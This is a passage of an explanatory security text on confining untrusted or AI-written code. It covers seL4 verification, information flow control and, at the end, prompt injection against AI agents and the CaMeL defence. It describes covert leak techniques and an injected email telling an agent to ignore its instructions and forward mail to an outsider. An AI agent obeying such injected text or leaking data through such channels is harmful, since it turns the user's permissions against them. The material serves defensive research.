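A narrow interface helps only if it limits what reaches the service. A mediator that forwards any web request to a package server exposes all the server's features, including administrative ones. If the mediator instead accepts only a package name and a version from a fixed list, and builds the request itself, an attacker controls much less of what reaches the server. The company can also limit what the service can do. If the package server has no internet connection and a separate process fills it with approved packages, an attacker who takes it over gains no direct route to the internet.

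## seL4: a kernel small enough to prove correct

Sandboxes, brokers and mediators all depend on the isolation kernel beneath them, and even small kernels have had serious flaws. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial operating systems built on microkernels. seL4 is small enough that its developers were able to prove mathematically that its code does what its specification says.

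### What the kernel does and what it leaves out

seL4 runs in the processor's privileged mode, where any mistake can damage the whole system. It has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, because its designers exclude every function that could run as an ordinary program. What remains is a short list:

- *Address spaces* determine which memory each program can use.
- *Threads* are the running activities that the kernel schedules on the processor.
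- *Message passing* lets one program call a function in another and receive the answer.
- *Capabilities* name all these objects, and a program can act on an object only by presenting a capability for it.

As on the payroll server described earlier, the drivers, file system and network stack run outside the kernel. The main exception is a small timer driver, which the kernel needs for scheduling.

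Suppose the invoice program from the first section runs on seL4. It holds one capability for receiving invoices and another for sending entries to the ledger component. When it sends an entry, the kernel checks that the second capability permits sending, then delivers the message. The program has no capability for the network driver, so no system call lets it contact the driver.

seL4 also has an unusual way of managing memory. At startup it gives all free memory to the first program, which divides it among the others. A program that wants a new thread has to supply the memory in which the kernel will keep the thread's records. A hostile program that creates thousands of threads therefore uses up its own memory and cannot exhaust the kernel's.

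The disadvantage is that seL4 does very little on its own. Heiser, one of its creators, calls it "the assembly language of OSes" and reports that most successful deployments involved either its creators or several graduates of their university. Developers can save work by running Linux in a virtual machine on seL4 and using Linux's drivers. Such systems are in commercial use, including in electric cars that NIO has sold since 2024.

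### From specification to machine code

The proof connects four descriptions of the same kernel. The sizes come from the original 2009 proof, which Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe in *seL4*.

| Description | What it contains | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | What each system call may do | 4,900 lines |
| Executable specification | How the kernel does it, including its data structures | 13,000 lines |
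| C code | The program that developers compile | 8,700 lines |
| Binary | The instructions that the processor runs | — |

The developers first wrote a 5,700-line prototype in Haskell, which is easier to reason about than C. A tool translated it into the executable specification, and programmers rewrote the prototype by hand in C for speed. Nobody has to trust either translation, because the proof is about the C code itself. The team wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant whose small proof kernel checks every step.

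The proof shows *refinement*. A lower-level description refines a higher-level one if everything the lower one can do is something the higher one allows. Consider Yield, the system call with which a thread gives up the processor. Threads A and B have high priority and are ready to run. Thread C is ready but has low priority, and thread D is waiting for a message. When A calls Yield, the three descriptions treat the choice of the next thread differently:

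1. The abstract specification sets no scheduling policy. It allows the kernel to pick any ready thread or the idle thread, so the permitted results are A, B, C and idle.
2. The executable specification adds priorities and turns, which leaves only B.
3. The C code finds B by following pointers through a linked list of ready threads.

The abstract specification permits B, so refinement holds in this case. If a bug made the C code switch to thread D, it would violate both specifications and the proof would fail. If a bug made it switch to thread C, the result would satisfy the abstract specification but not the executable one, so the proof would still fail. The abstract specification guarantees that the next thread is ready to run, but not that high-priority threads go first.

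The general argument uses a relation *R* that links each abstract state *σ* to the concrete states *s* that represent it. For every possible step, the developers had to prove:

*If R(σ, s) and s → s′, then there is a σ′ such that σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′).*

Any step the code can take therefore has a matching step in the specification, and the two states still correspond afterwards. Repeating the argument extends this to any number of system calls. In the model, user programs can change the memory they control in any way between calls, so the theorem covers programs that Klein and colleagues describe as "benign, buggy, or malicious". The guarantee does not depend on who wrote the program above the kernel or why, so it still holds if the generator is adversarial.

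Most of the work went into *invariants*, facts that stay true whatever the kernel does. One of the simpler ones is that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. Klein and colleagues had to show that every operation preserves every invariant, even those that seem unrelated to the operation. The proof rules out buffer overflows, null pointer errors and system calls that never finish, provided its assumptions are true.

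The 2009 proof covered the kernel only down to its C code and assumed that the compiler, a program of hundreds of thousands of lines, translated that code correctly. Later work removed this assumption for some processors. *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2024) describes how tools translate both the C code and the finished binary into the same simplified form, after which automated solvers try to prove, piece by piece, that the two behave identically. If they succeed, the proof covers the binary itself, so it holds even if the compiler was faulty or malicious.

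### What the proof found and what it cost

Klein and colleagues found 160 bugs when they compared the C code with the executable specification. Testing, early use and automated analysis had found only 16 of them. Most were simple mistakes, such as misreading the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a vulnerability. The earlier comparison between the two specifications had led to about 500 changes, half of them because of bugs in the design.

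These numbers show how many flaws can remain after ordinary testing in a small program written by skilled programmers. They do not give a detection rate for human review, which the developers did not measure.

The cost depends on what one counts:

| Part of the work, to 2009 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Specification, prototype and C code | 2.5 |
| Proof specific to seL4 | 11 |
| Research, proof tools and reusable libraries | 9 |

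Klein and colleagues estimate that the proof took about 20 person-years. *Proof Statistics*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives about 25 for the whole project, including design and documentation. The proof was 200,000 lines long and covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, so each line of code it covered took about 27 lines of proof. It left out 1,200 lines of startup code and 600 lines of assembly language. The developers thought a second kernel of this kind would take about eight person-years, including the code, because they could reuse the tools.

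The proof grew to about 500,000 lines in 2015 and well over a million by 2026, as the developers added features, processors and security theorems. They accept a change to the main version of the kernel only if it comes with any repairs the proofs need. The effort those repairs take depends more on how a change interacts with the rest of the kernel than on its length. In the original project, a system call that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a person-week to prove. A faster way to reply to messages changed less than 5% of the code but took about one person-year to verify, because it broke invariants that other parts relied on.

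In a 2026 article, Heiser says that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A core twice as large would then take four times as much effort to prove, so *C*, the effort of checking each line of the core in the earlier comparison, would rise as the core grew. Dividing a program into *k* independent parts could ideally cut the total effort to 1/*k*, but the parts of a microkernel depend on one another too much for this to help. seL4's approach is therefore unlikely to work for an entire operating system, at least with handwritten proofs.

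### The settings that the security theorems require

A kernel can correctly implement a bad specification, such as one that lets every program read everything. The developers therefore also proved that the specification protects integrity, availability and confidentiality. They express confidentiality as noninterference, which means that one program's secrets don't affect anything another program can observe. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) dates the integrity proof to 2011 and the confidentiality proof to 2013.

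The theorems hold only for correctly configured systems. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists two of the conditions. For integrity, components that are supposed to be isolated must not have write access to each other. If a designer accidentally gives the invoice program and the network driver a shared page of memory, seL4 will let them exchange invoices through it. For confidentiality, the two components must also be in different *scheduling domains*, which are groups of threads that take separate turns on the processor. The confidentiality theorem doesn't apply to components in the same domain, even if they share no memory.

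Checking the settings by hand would be laborious. In Heiser's 2024 example, a system of four ordinary components and one virtual machine needs hundreds or even thousands of kernel objects. Designers instead describe the components and their connections in a tool such as CAmkES, which generates a complete list of capabilities and the program that distributes them at startup. A reviewer can then check the short description instead of the full list, as long as the tool translates it correctly.

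The proofs cover part of this translation. On one 32-bit Arm configuration, they show that the startup program leaves the system in the state the list describes. Heiser wrote in 2024 that the proofs for CAmkES itself were still incomplete. *Verifying the seL4 Microkit* (Weibel, Kocsis and colleagues, 2024) reports automated proofs for a simpler tool, covering its library and the translation of its system descriptions into lists of capabilities.

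### Which versions have a proof

seL4 is verified only for particular combinations of processor and features. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with newer announcements in its *seL4 News*, both as of early December 2026. A dash means the Foundation does not list the proof as complete.

| Configuration (single core) | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary |
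|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm with virtual machines | Yes | — | — | — |
| 64-bit Arm with virtual machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | — |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reported separately |
| 64-bit RISC-V with real-time extensions | Yes | — | — | — |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | — | — | — |

The seL4 blog microkerneldude reports a binary proof for RISC-V that is missing from the Foundation's list. On x86, the processor type in most servers, the proof does not cover virtual machines or include the security theorems. The real-time extensions let a designer limit how much processor time each program uses.

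None of these proofs covers a kernel that runs on several processor cores at once. The developers are working on a proof for a *multikernel*, in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel. Nearly all current phones and servers have several cores, so a company that wants the full guarantee has to use only one core or wait for that proof. The proofs also exclude the IOMMU, the hardware that restricts devices' access to memory. Neutrality, a company that joined the seL4 Foundation in 2026, is extending the proof and the range of supported hardware to build Atoll, a platform for running different customers' programs on shared servers.

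### The assumptions, and the bugs found in them

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* names the remaining places where a fault could break the guarantee:

- *Assembly code:* about 340 lines on Arm, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel.
- *Hardware:* the processor works as its formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- *Caches and address translation:* the kernel manages the processor's temporary stores correctly.
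- *Startup code:* about 1,200 lines bring the kernel into its initial state.
- *The kernel's own memory:* people, rather than Isabelle, decided which conditions make its view of memory reliable, and they could have missed one.
- *Direct memory access (DMA):* devices that use it are absent or behave correctly.
- *Side channels:* the hardware model includes every way information could leak. The Foundation says this is false, because the model leaves out timing, so the confidentiality theorem does not cover timing leaks.

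The proof also assumes that Isabelle's proof kernel is correct, which the developers consider the least worrying assumption, and that the specification means what people think it means. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that developers still lack the formal account of the kernel's system calls they would need to prove things about programs that run on seL4.

The seL4 Foundation states that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in verified code since 2009, or an integrity defect since the integrity proof. This is the project's own record, but the project publishes its defects in detail, and they are consistent with the claim. People have found small defects in every class of unverified code in verified configurations, and worse ones in unverified configurations. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (July 2024) lists a fix for a null pointer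 error, a kind of error the proof rules out where it applies. The error could crash the kernel in a configuration for multiple cores and virtual machines.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) describes two flaws that fell outside the proof. The first could crash the whole system, and it also affected verified versions on 32-bit Arm. When a program asked the kernel to clean the cache for a page of memory that was no longer in use, the kernel did not check whether the page was in use, and the processor raised a fault. The flaw was present in every earlier release. The C proof did not reveal it because the proof assumes that cache operations have no effect on the kernel. Klein and colleagues had noted in 2009 that this assumption was "only true if they are used correctly". A program could trigger the crash only if it held particular capabilities, which systems built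 with CAmkES or the Microkit do not give their components.

The second flaw was in seL4's virtual machine support on x86, which has no proof. A hostile *virtual machine monitor*, the program that manages a virtual machine, could work with its guest to run arbitrary code inside the kernel. Heiser wrote in 2024 that designers need not trust this monitor, because seL4 isolates it like any other program. That is the intended design, but on x86 the isolation depended on the unproved code, and three successive versions contained the flaw.

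The following release, 17.0.0, concentrated on code outside the proofs. The Foundation recommended that users upgrade, and thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues fixed in the release. Users of seL4 therefore still have to apply security updates, although both reviewers and attackers can use the proof to identify the few parts worth searching.

### Tests against attackers

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tried seL4 on existing aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. One aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Its mission computer originally ran Linux. Engineers first moved the existing software into a virtual machine on seL4, then divided it so that less trusted parts, such as the camera software, ran separately from the parts that mattered for flight. A red team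 (testers acting as attackers) received full control of the camera's virtual machine but could not break out of it.

This is a relevant test for AI-written code, which also starts inside its compartment. The engineers did not have to rewrite the camera software or prove it correct, because the flight no longer depended on it. But a red team has limited time, so its failure is weaker evidence than a proof. The result also applies only to the complete system the engineers built, including its settings, and another team could divide the same software badly.

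DARPA held a public "steal this drone" challenge at the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference, and Heiser reports that nobody compromised the system based on seL4.

### Speed

Dividing an operating system into separate programs makes the processor switch between them more often, and for years this made microkernels slow. *Why Change the Kernel When You Have seL4?* (Heiser, 2025) cites a 2019 measurement by other researchers in which a message and its reply took 986 processor cycles on seL4. The hardware alone accounts for at least 790 of these. The same exchange took 8,157 cycles on Zircon, Google's microkernel.

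Heiser's group built LionsOS, an operating system for devices with a fixed purpose, to find out what this means for a complete system. In its network system, a driver operates the network card, other components share the card among programs, and each program has its own copy of the code that handles internet protocols. When a packet arrives and a program answers it, LionsOS switches between programs 15 times, compared with twice for Linux.

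Heiser estimated that the extra switches could use 17% of a processor core on a fully loaded one-gigabit connection, but LionsOS used less processor time than Linux in the measurements. On a small Arm board that sent each packet back to its source, Linux needed 1.8 to 3.5 times as much processing per byte as LionsOS at the loads Heiser marks. Replies from LionsOS also arrived roughly 3 to 10 times sooner. Under load, each component handles several packets before it wakes the next one, which avoids many of the switches.

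LionsOS also runs much less code. Heiser counts fewer than 1,000 lines in its shared network system, compared with about a million in Linux. A second-year student wrote a driver for one network controller in 569 lines instead of 4,775. A person can closely read components this short, and early trials suggest that automated tools could prove some of them correct.

The comparison favours LionsOS in one respect, because LionsOS leaves out many features that Linux has. The designer fixes its components and their connections when building the system, and each policy suits a single use. The results show that isolation on seL4 need not be slow, but an ordinary Linux program would not necessarily run faster if moved there. Heiser's group is still in the early stages of building a general-purpose system.

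### An access-control system with AI-written parts

*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, which puts access rules into a message format so that a proven parser enforces them, also describes a complete system on seL4. It decides whether a web request may reach an application. Eight components run in separate compartments, with connections only where the design calls for them. A request passes through these stages:

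1. A driver for an Intel network card, a network stack and a program that decrypts web traffic receive the request. None of them has a proof.
2. An *extractor*, with a proof, reads the request and reduces it to a few fields of fixed size. It gets the user's role from a separate login component, so an attacker cannot claim a role by writing it into the request.
3. A short piece of code without a proof copies the fields and up to eight access rules into a 75-byte record.
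4. The *policy gate* checks the record with its proven parser, and the request goes on to the application only if a rule permits it.

The researchers wrote the gate's specification in 245 lines, and the EverParse tool generated 3,966 lines of C from it. An administrator can change the rules without a new proof, because the existing one covers every rule the format can express. The check takes at most 17 billionths of a second.

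The researchers used Anthropic's Claude to help write the network driver, the use that best fits the confined design. An error in the driver could block requests, but the driver cannot alter the gate's decision as long as it stays in its compartment. Keeping it there requires a working IOMMU as well as seL4's proof, because network cards of this type use DMA. The researchers acknowledge that the version of seL4 they used is not the fully verified one.

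Claude also helped with parts that the system has to trust. A proof checker confirmed that the extractor's code meets its specification, so it matters little who wrote the code. But the checker cannot confirm that the specification, which Claude also helped write, expresses what the researchers wanted. It also did not check the description of the eight compartments and their connections, which Claude helped write too. If that description contained an extra connection that bypassed the gate, seL4 would allow it. Someone therefore has to read both documents carefully, along with the code that builds the 75-byte record, where one mistake could put a field in the wrong position.

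The login component also needs review. If it gives an ordinary user the administrator's role, the gate will apply the administrator's rules to that user, even if the gate itself works correctly. The program that decrypts traffic is also a risk because it handles requests before the extractor receives them and could change what a logged-in user asked for. The complete system passed all seven of the researchers' tests in a simulator, but none of the tests included a hostile component inside the system.

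## Information flow control: following data after access is granted

Suppose an AI system writes a delivery planner for a shop. The planner has to read customers' addresses and download road maps from the internet. Under least privilege it gets only these two permissions, and a careful reviewer would approve both. But together they let the planner send out the addresses hidden in a map request.

Access control determines who may read the list. *Information flow control* (IFC) enforces rules on where the data may go afterwards. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) points out that neither access control nor encryption directly enforces such rules. Encryption can protect the list on its way to the planner, but the planner has to decrypt it to plan a route.

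An IFC system could let the planner download its maps first. Once the planner opened the customer list, it would lose its network connection and could send output only to places cleared for customer data, such as the dispatcher's screen. Nobody would have to read the planner's code to know that it could not send the list out.

### Labels and the rule for combining them

An IFC system attaches a *label* to each file, variable or process. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, worked out the mathematics. Each label stands for a class of information, *A → B* means that information in class *A* may flow into class *B*, and *⊕* combines two classes. If a program computes a value from data in classes *A₁* to *Aₙ*, it may store the result in an object of class *B* only if:

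*A₁ ⊕ A₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → B*

In one of Denning's examples, a computer holds medical, financial and criminal records. A label is a set of these properties, *⊕* is the union of two sets, and *A → B* holds if *B* contains everything in *A*. A report based on medical and financial records gets the label {medical, financial}. A program may copy it into a file labelled with all three properties, but not into one labelled only {medical}.

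Classes ordered this way form a *lattice*, in which any two classes have a single lowest class above both and a single highest class below both. Denning argued that consistency requires this structure. The order must be transitive, because forbidding a program to copy *a* to *c* is pointless if it may copy *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*. A combined class must also be at least as restricted as each of its parts, because adding *a* to *b* copies *a* when *b* is zero.

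The same mathematics protects integrity if the direction is reversed. *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* (Krohn, Yip et al., 2007) describes Flume, an IFC system for Linux that gives each process *p* a secrecy label *S(p)* and an integrity label *I(p)*. Each label is a set of *tags*, and each tag stands for one kind of data or one guarantee.

| | Secrecy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
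| Meaning of a tag | The process may have seen this kind of data | Every input had this guarantee |
| Label of combined data | All tags of either input | Only tags that both inputs have |
| *p* may send to *q* if | *S(p) ⊆ S(q)* | *I(q) ⊆ I(p)* |
| Trusted exception | Declassification removes a tag | Endorsement adds a tag |

For example, an administrator who wants only uncorrupted editors to change the computer's startup script can require a "vendor-certified" integrity tag for such changes. An editor must give up the tag before loading an uncertified library, and then it can no longer change the script.

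### Noninterference

Labels are meant to guarantee *noninterference*, the property that seL4's developers proved for confidentiality. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined it by comparing what a user sees with and without another group's commands. Let *w* be any sequence of commands, *w∖G* the same sequence without the commands from group *G*, and *out(w, u)* what user *u* sees at the end. Group *G* does not interfere with *u* if, for every *w*:

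*out(w, u) = out(w∖G, u)*

For a single program, the usual version requires that two runs differing only in their secret inputs look the same to a public observer. If the shop swapped its customer list for another, someone watching the delivery planner's network traffic should notice no difference.

The definition of noninterference compares two runs of a program, so neither a test that runs the program once nor a mediator that watches a single run can reveal a violation. Practical systems therefore enforce stricter rules that imply noninterference, but these rules also reject some harmless programs.

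### Three lines that defeat taint tracking

*Taint tracking* marks data from a given source and anything computed from it. Suppose *a* is a secret that is either true or false, and *b* is a public variable that starts as false. The statement `b := a` copies the secret into *b*, so a taint tracker marks *b*. This kind of direct copying is called an *explicit flow*.

The statement `if a then b := true` also makes *b* equal to *a*, but a tracker that follows only assigned values misses this because the constant "true" carries no mark. This is an *implicit flow*, in which the secret affects *b* by deciding whether an assignment happens.

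A more careful tracker could mark everything that the program assigns inside a branch that depends on marked data. Denning presents a short program by J. S. Fenton that defeats this method too:

```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

| After | If *a* is true | If *a* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | *b* and *c* are false and unmarked | *b* and *c* are false and unmarked |
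| Line 2 | *c* is still false and unmarked | *c* is true and marked |
| Line 3 | *b* is true and unmarked | *b* is still false and unmarked |

Either way, *b* ends up equal to *a* and has no mark. When *a* is true, the program skips the assignment in line 2, so the tracker doesn't mark *c*, even though *c* staying false reveals the secret.

In Denning's solution, the compiler works out which variables each branch could change before the program runs. It then adds instructions that mark those variables at the end of the branch, whether or not the assignments took place.

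Simple taint tracking can still catch accidental leaks, such as a program that writes a password to a log. But an adversarial generator could put Fenton's three lines in a loop and copy a whole file one bit at a time.

### Enforcement in the language and in the operating system

A compiler can also check information flows and reject an unsafe program. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, by Denning and Denning, describes a check simple enough to add to most compilers. The programmer declares a label for each variable. For every branch, the compiler confirms that the label of the condition may flow to the label of each variable assigned inside. If `a` were declared secret and `b` public, the compiler would reject both `b := a` and `if a then b := true`.

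Compile-time checking also prevents a leak that run-time checks can create. Denning notes that a program could deliberately break a rule whenever a secret bit is 1, letting its author read the secret from the error log. But compile-time checking misses flows that the program text does not show, such as those possible when the language does not check array bounds.

Jif, a language based on Java, performs most of its label checks at compile time. It tracks individual variables and lets data owners, rather than a central security officer, decide what to release. Developers have to rewrite an application in Jif to benefit. *Laminar* (Roy, Porter and colleagues) adds that enforcement in the language gives no guarantees about files and network connections.

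An operating system can control those, and it can label a whole process whatever language its code is in. Asbestos, a research system from 2005, automatically raised a process's label when the process received labelled data. Krohn and Tromer, in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System*, show that this recreates Fenton's problem between processes. In their example, process *p* wants to pass the secret bits 01 to an unlabelled process *q*:

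1. *q* writes down 00 as its first guess and starts two unlabelled helpers, one for each bit.
2. *p* sends a message to the first helper, because the first bit is 0. Asbestos raises that helper's label, so it can no longer report to *q* without raising *q*'s label too.
3. *p* sends nothing to the second helper, because the second bit is 1.
4. After a fixed wait, the second helper is still unlabelled and tells *q* to change its bit to 1. *q* now has 01 and no label.

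Krohn and Tromer estimate that this method could leak thousands of bits per second with more helpers. Two later systems, HiStar and Flume, prevent this leak by requiring each process to request a higher label before it can receive labelled data. A helper cannot receive data from *p* until it requests the label, and after that it can no longer send data to *q*.

| System | What carries a label | Main trusted software | Existing programs |
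|---|---|---|---|
| Jif | Variables | Compiler, language runtime, operating system | Need rewriting |
| Asbestos | Processes | New isolation kernel | Need moving to a new system |
| HiStar | Threads, memory, files | New isolation kernel of under 16,000 lines | Run through a Unix-like library |
| Flume | Processes, files | Linux and a reference monitor | Run on Linux with some changes |

### A virus scanner and its 110-line wrapper

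In *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*, Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues use a virus scanner to show how little code a reviewer might have to trust. ClamAV, an open-source scanner, has more than 40,000 lines of code. It has to read a user's private files, and a separate update program has to fetch new virus definitions from the internet. The scanner's developers may also need to change it quickly when a new threat appears, which leaves little time for review.

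Denying the scanner a network connection would not be enough to prevent leaks on Linux. A hostile scanner could use the mail program to send the files, take over another process, or leave the data in a shared temporary folder for the update program to send. It could even encode the data in its name in the list of running processes. An administrator would have to find and block each route separately.

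HiStar blocks these routes with a single rule about labels. Suppose a user named Bob scans his files:

1. Bob's files carry a tag that prevents the update program from reading them.
2. Bob starts a 110-line program called `wrap`, which has all his permissions. It creates a new tag, *v*, and a private temporary folder.
3. `wrap` starts the scanner with tag *v* and permission to read Bob's files. Any helper program that the scanner starts gets the same tag.
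4. The isolation kernel stops data tagged *v* from reaching anything without the tag, including the network, the update program and Bob's own files. The scanner can still read the virus definitions, because data may flow from unlabelled to labelled places.
5. `wrap`, the only program that can remove *v*, reads the scanner's result and shows it to Bob.

The scanner's 40,000 lines are no longer in the TCB for the secrecy of Bob's files. Even an attacker who used an update to replace ClamAV with their own program could not send the files out. Reviewers have to check `wrap`, the labels, and the isolation kernel and hardware that every application shares. Scanning a 100-megabyte file took 18.7 seconds with or without `wrap`.

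The scanner could still report an infected file as clean. It could also leak data by varying its use of the processor, a timing channel that Zeldovich and colleagues did not know how to close. `wrap` limits such leaks by stopping the scanner after a set time.

HiStar's login system uses the same approach. It needs no process like OpenSSH's privileged monitor, which has to be correct because it can start a session for any user. HiStar's login program labels the password before passing it to the user's authentication service, so even a malicious service can reveal only whether the password was right. The logging, directory and authentication services have 58, 188 and 233 lines and share another 400 lines of supporting code.

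### One place for a wiki's access checks

Krohn and colleagues tested Flume on MoinMoin, a program for shared web pages with more than 91,000 lines of code. MoinMoin checked whether a user could read a page in 41 places, and whether the user could change one in 19. If a programmer forgot one check, private pages could leak. Code that an AI system adds quickly could easily lack a check too.

The Flume version moves this responsibility into a new trusted program of about 1,000 lines. When a user requests a page, this program starts the wiki code with tags for the data that the user may read. The wiki code cannot remove the tags, so it must return its output to the trusted program, which sends it only to that user's browser. A missing check in the wiki code can no longer reveal another user's page.

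The researchers found five recently reported flaws that bypassed MoinMoin's access checks. Three were in the version they used, including one in a feature they had switched off. They left the other two in the code and confirmed that Flume stopped them from revealing private data. Moving MoinMoin to Flume also exposed an undocumented flaw. A user named Bob could learn whether a secret page called "ReasonsToFireBob" existed by trying to create a page with the same name.

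Two blocked flaws are a small sample, and Flume's developers ran the test themselves. Flume also depends on Linux, so an attacker who controlled the kernel could ignore every label. Krohn and Tromer proved noninterference for a mathematical model of Flume but did not prove that Flume's 30,000 lines of code match the model.

### Declassification and endorsement

Strict noninterference rules out many ordinary programs. The lecture slides *Information-flow Security* point out that noninterference forbids a password check, because the answer depends on the stored password. It also forbids sending an encrypted message over a public network, because the encrypted text depends on the secret. Useful systems therefore need *declassification*, a trusted step that releases secret data, and *endorsement*, a trusted step that accepts untrusted data as trustworthy.

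A lattice cannot express these exceptions because its flow relation is transitive. If the customer list may flow to an encryption program, and that program's output may flow to the network, then the list may also flow directly to the network. Goguen and Meseguer did not assume transitivity, and John Rushby's *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies* (1992) developed their definition for policies that are not transitive.

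Under this version, *intransitive noninterference*, a secret action may affect what an observer sees only if an approved route carries its effects onward. Suppose the delivery planner writes an address, the encryption program encrypts and sends it, and the planner then writes a second address. What an observer on the network sees may depend on the first address but not on the second. This guarantees that no secret information bypasses the encryption program. Someone still has to review that program, because the definition does not limit what it may release.

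A reviewer also has to consider how other code could use a declassifier. Sabelfeld (2009) gives the example of an electronic wallet with a secret balance. When the user wants to buy something, the program releases only whether the balance covers the price. If it does, the program subtracts the price from the balance and adds it to a public total. A hostile program can choose its own prices and make several purchases. If the balance is 13, it can try 8, 4, 2 and 1:

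| Price | Balance before | Enough money? | Public total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13 | Yes | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | Yes | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | No | 12 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 13 |

After four attempts, three of them successful, the public total equals the original balance. Sabelfeld describes a stricter rule, *delimited release*, which accepts a single purchase but rejects this loop. It rejects the loop because the loop changes the balance and then releases another fact about it. A declassifier can also limit how often it answers. HiStar's login system, for instance, limits password guesses for each login attempt it records.

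Endorsement can bring a large program back into the TCB. Zeldovich and colleagues suggest that a company could let files from the internet into its internal network once they pass a virus check. If ClamAV did the checking, the network's integrity would depend on its results. All 40,000 lines of ClamAV would then belong to the TCB for the network's integrity, even though HiStar keeps them out of the TCB for the secrecy of Bob's files.

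### What information flow control costs

Labels tend to spread because a process that reads data from many people collects all their tags. It then needs permission for each tag before it can publish anything. Krohn and colleagues left page indexing, hit counters and translation out of their wiki because these features share files between users, which Flume treats as a leak. They could have restored them by writing special declassifiers, but each one would have needed review. *M*, the number of permissions to review in the earlier comparison, would then grow as AI adds features.

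Designers can instead tolerate some leaks. HiStar's Unix-like library can let a labelled program reveal when it exits, how much storage it needs and the names of the files it creates. Programs that need stricter secrecy can turn these leaks off, but then some ordinary software may not work.

Someone also has to supply the labels. Denning's compile-time check requires programmers to declare a label for every object in a program. Flume needs far fewer labels because it treats a whole process as one unit. Even so, Krohn and colleagues changed about 1,000 lines of MoinMoin and wrote the new trusted program.

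The effect on speed varies widely:

| Task | Ordinary system | With IFC |
|---|---|---|
| Start a small program (HiStar) | 0.18 milliseconds | 1.35 milliseconds |
| Build the HiStar kernel (HiStar) | 4.7 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Open an existing file (Flume) | 3.2 microseconds | 110.3 microseconds |
| Read wiki pages (Flume) | — | 43% slower |
| Change wiki pages (Flume) | — | 34% slower |

The ordinary system is Linux in each case. Labels are only part of the reason for the differences. HiStar was a young system with a different design, and starting a program on it took 317 system calls, compared with 9 on Linux. Krohn and colleagues attribute most of Flume's delay to running its monitor as an ordinary process outside the Linux kernel.

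Few developers adopted these methods. Sabelfeld and Myers cited about 150 papers in their 2003 survey, yet Geoffrey Smith later wrote that various challenges had kept information flow analysis of programs from being widely used in practice. Zeldovich and colleagues had never administered a HiStar system in everyday use. Newer designs such as CaMeL and FIDES apply information flow control to AI agents, which often read private data and untrusted text in the same task.

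## Information flow control in systems driven by language models

An IFC system must determine which inputs could have affected each output. A compiler can often do this for an ordinary program by following its assignments and branches, but nobody can do the same for a language model. The model's *context*, the text it works from, combines the user's request with everything it has read since, and any word there may influence any word it produces. The only safe label for its output is therefore the combined label of the whole context.

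Information flow control is difficult for an AI *agent*, a language model that can call *tools*, such as functions that read mail or make payments. The result of each call is added to the context, which the model uses to choose the next call. After the agent reads one untrusted email, a cautious system therefore has to treat every later call as untrusted too.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, measured how blocking risky calls that depend on untrusted text affects an agent's ability to complete tasks. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace chat) environments. When they labelled the context of a basic agent running GPT-4o and blocked such calls, the share of banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, and the share of Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

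### Prompt injection

In a *prompt injection* attack, someone writes text that makes a language model follow unintended instructions. The attacker may be the user (direct injection) or may hide the instructions in an email, web page or document that an agent will read while working for someone else (indirect injection). In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of recent project emails, and one of the emails tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. An agent that obeys is a confused deputy, because it uses the user's permissions on the attacker's behalf.

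Databases once had a similar weakness. Programs pasted a user's text into a database command, so an attacker could type text that the database ran as part of the command. Developers solved this by setting the command's structure before adding the user's text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from data. The same repair therefore does not work inside a model.

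Training and filters can make injection less likely to succeed, but they can't guarantee that it fails. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study of twelve defences. The reported success rate of attacks was almost zero for most of them, but attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, increasing the number of attempts from one to a hundred raised the attack success rate from 4.7% to 63.0%.

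### CaMeL writes the plan before reading the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that limits what injected text can do when it fools a model. CaMeL builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. The *privileged model* receives only the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions, and writes a short program in restricted Python. The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

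Suppose a user writes, "Tell Bob the meeting is at 3pm. His new address is in Alice's last email." The plan might look like this, adapted from an example by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*:

```
message = read_last_email("Alice")
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", message)
send_email(address, "The meeting is at 3pm")
```

CaMeL then carries out the task in four steps:

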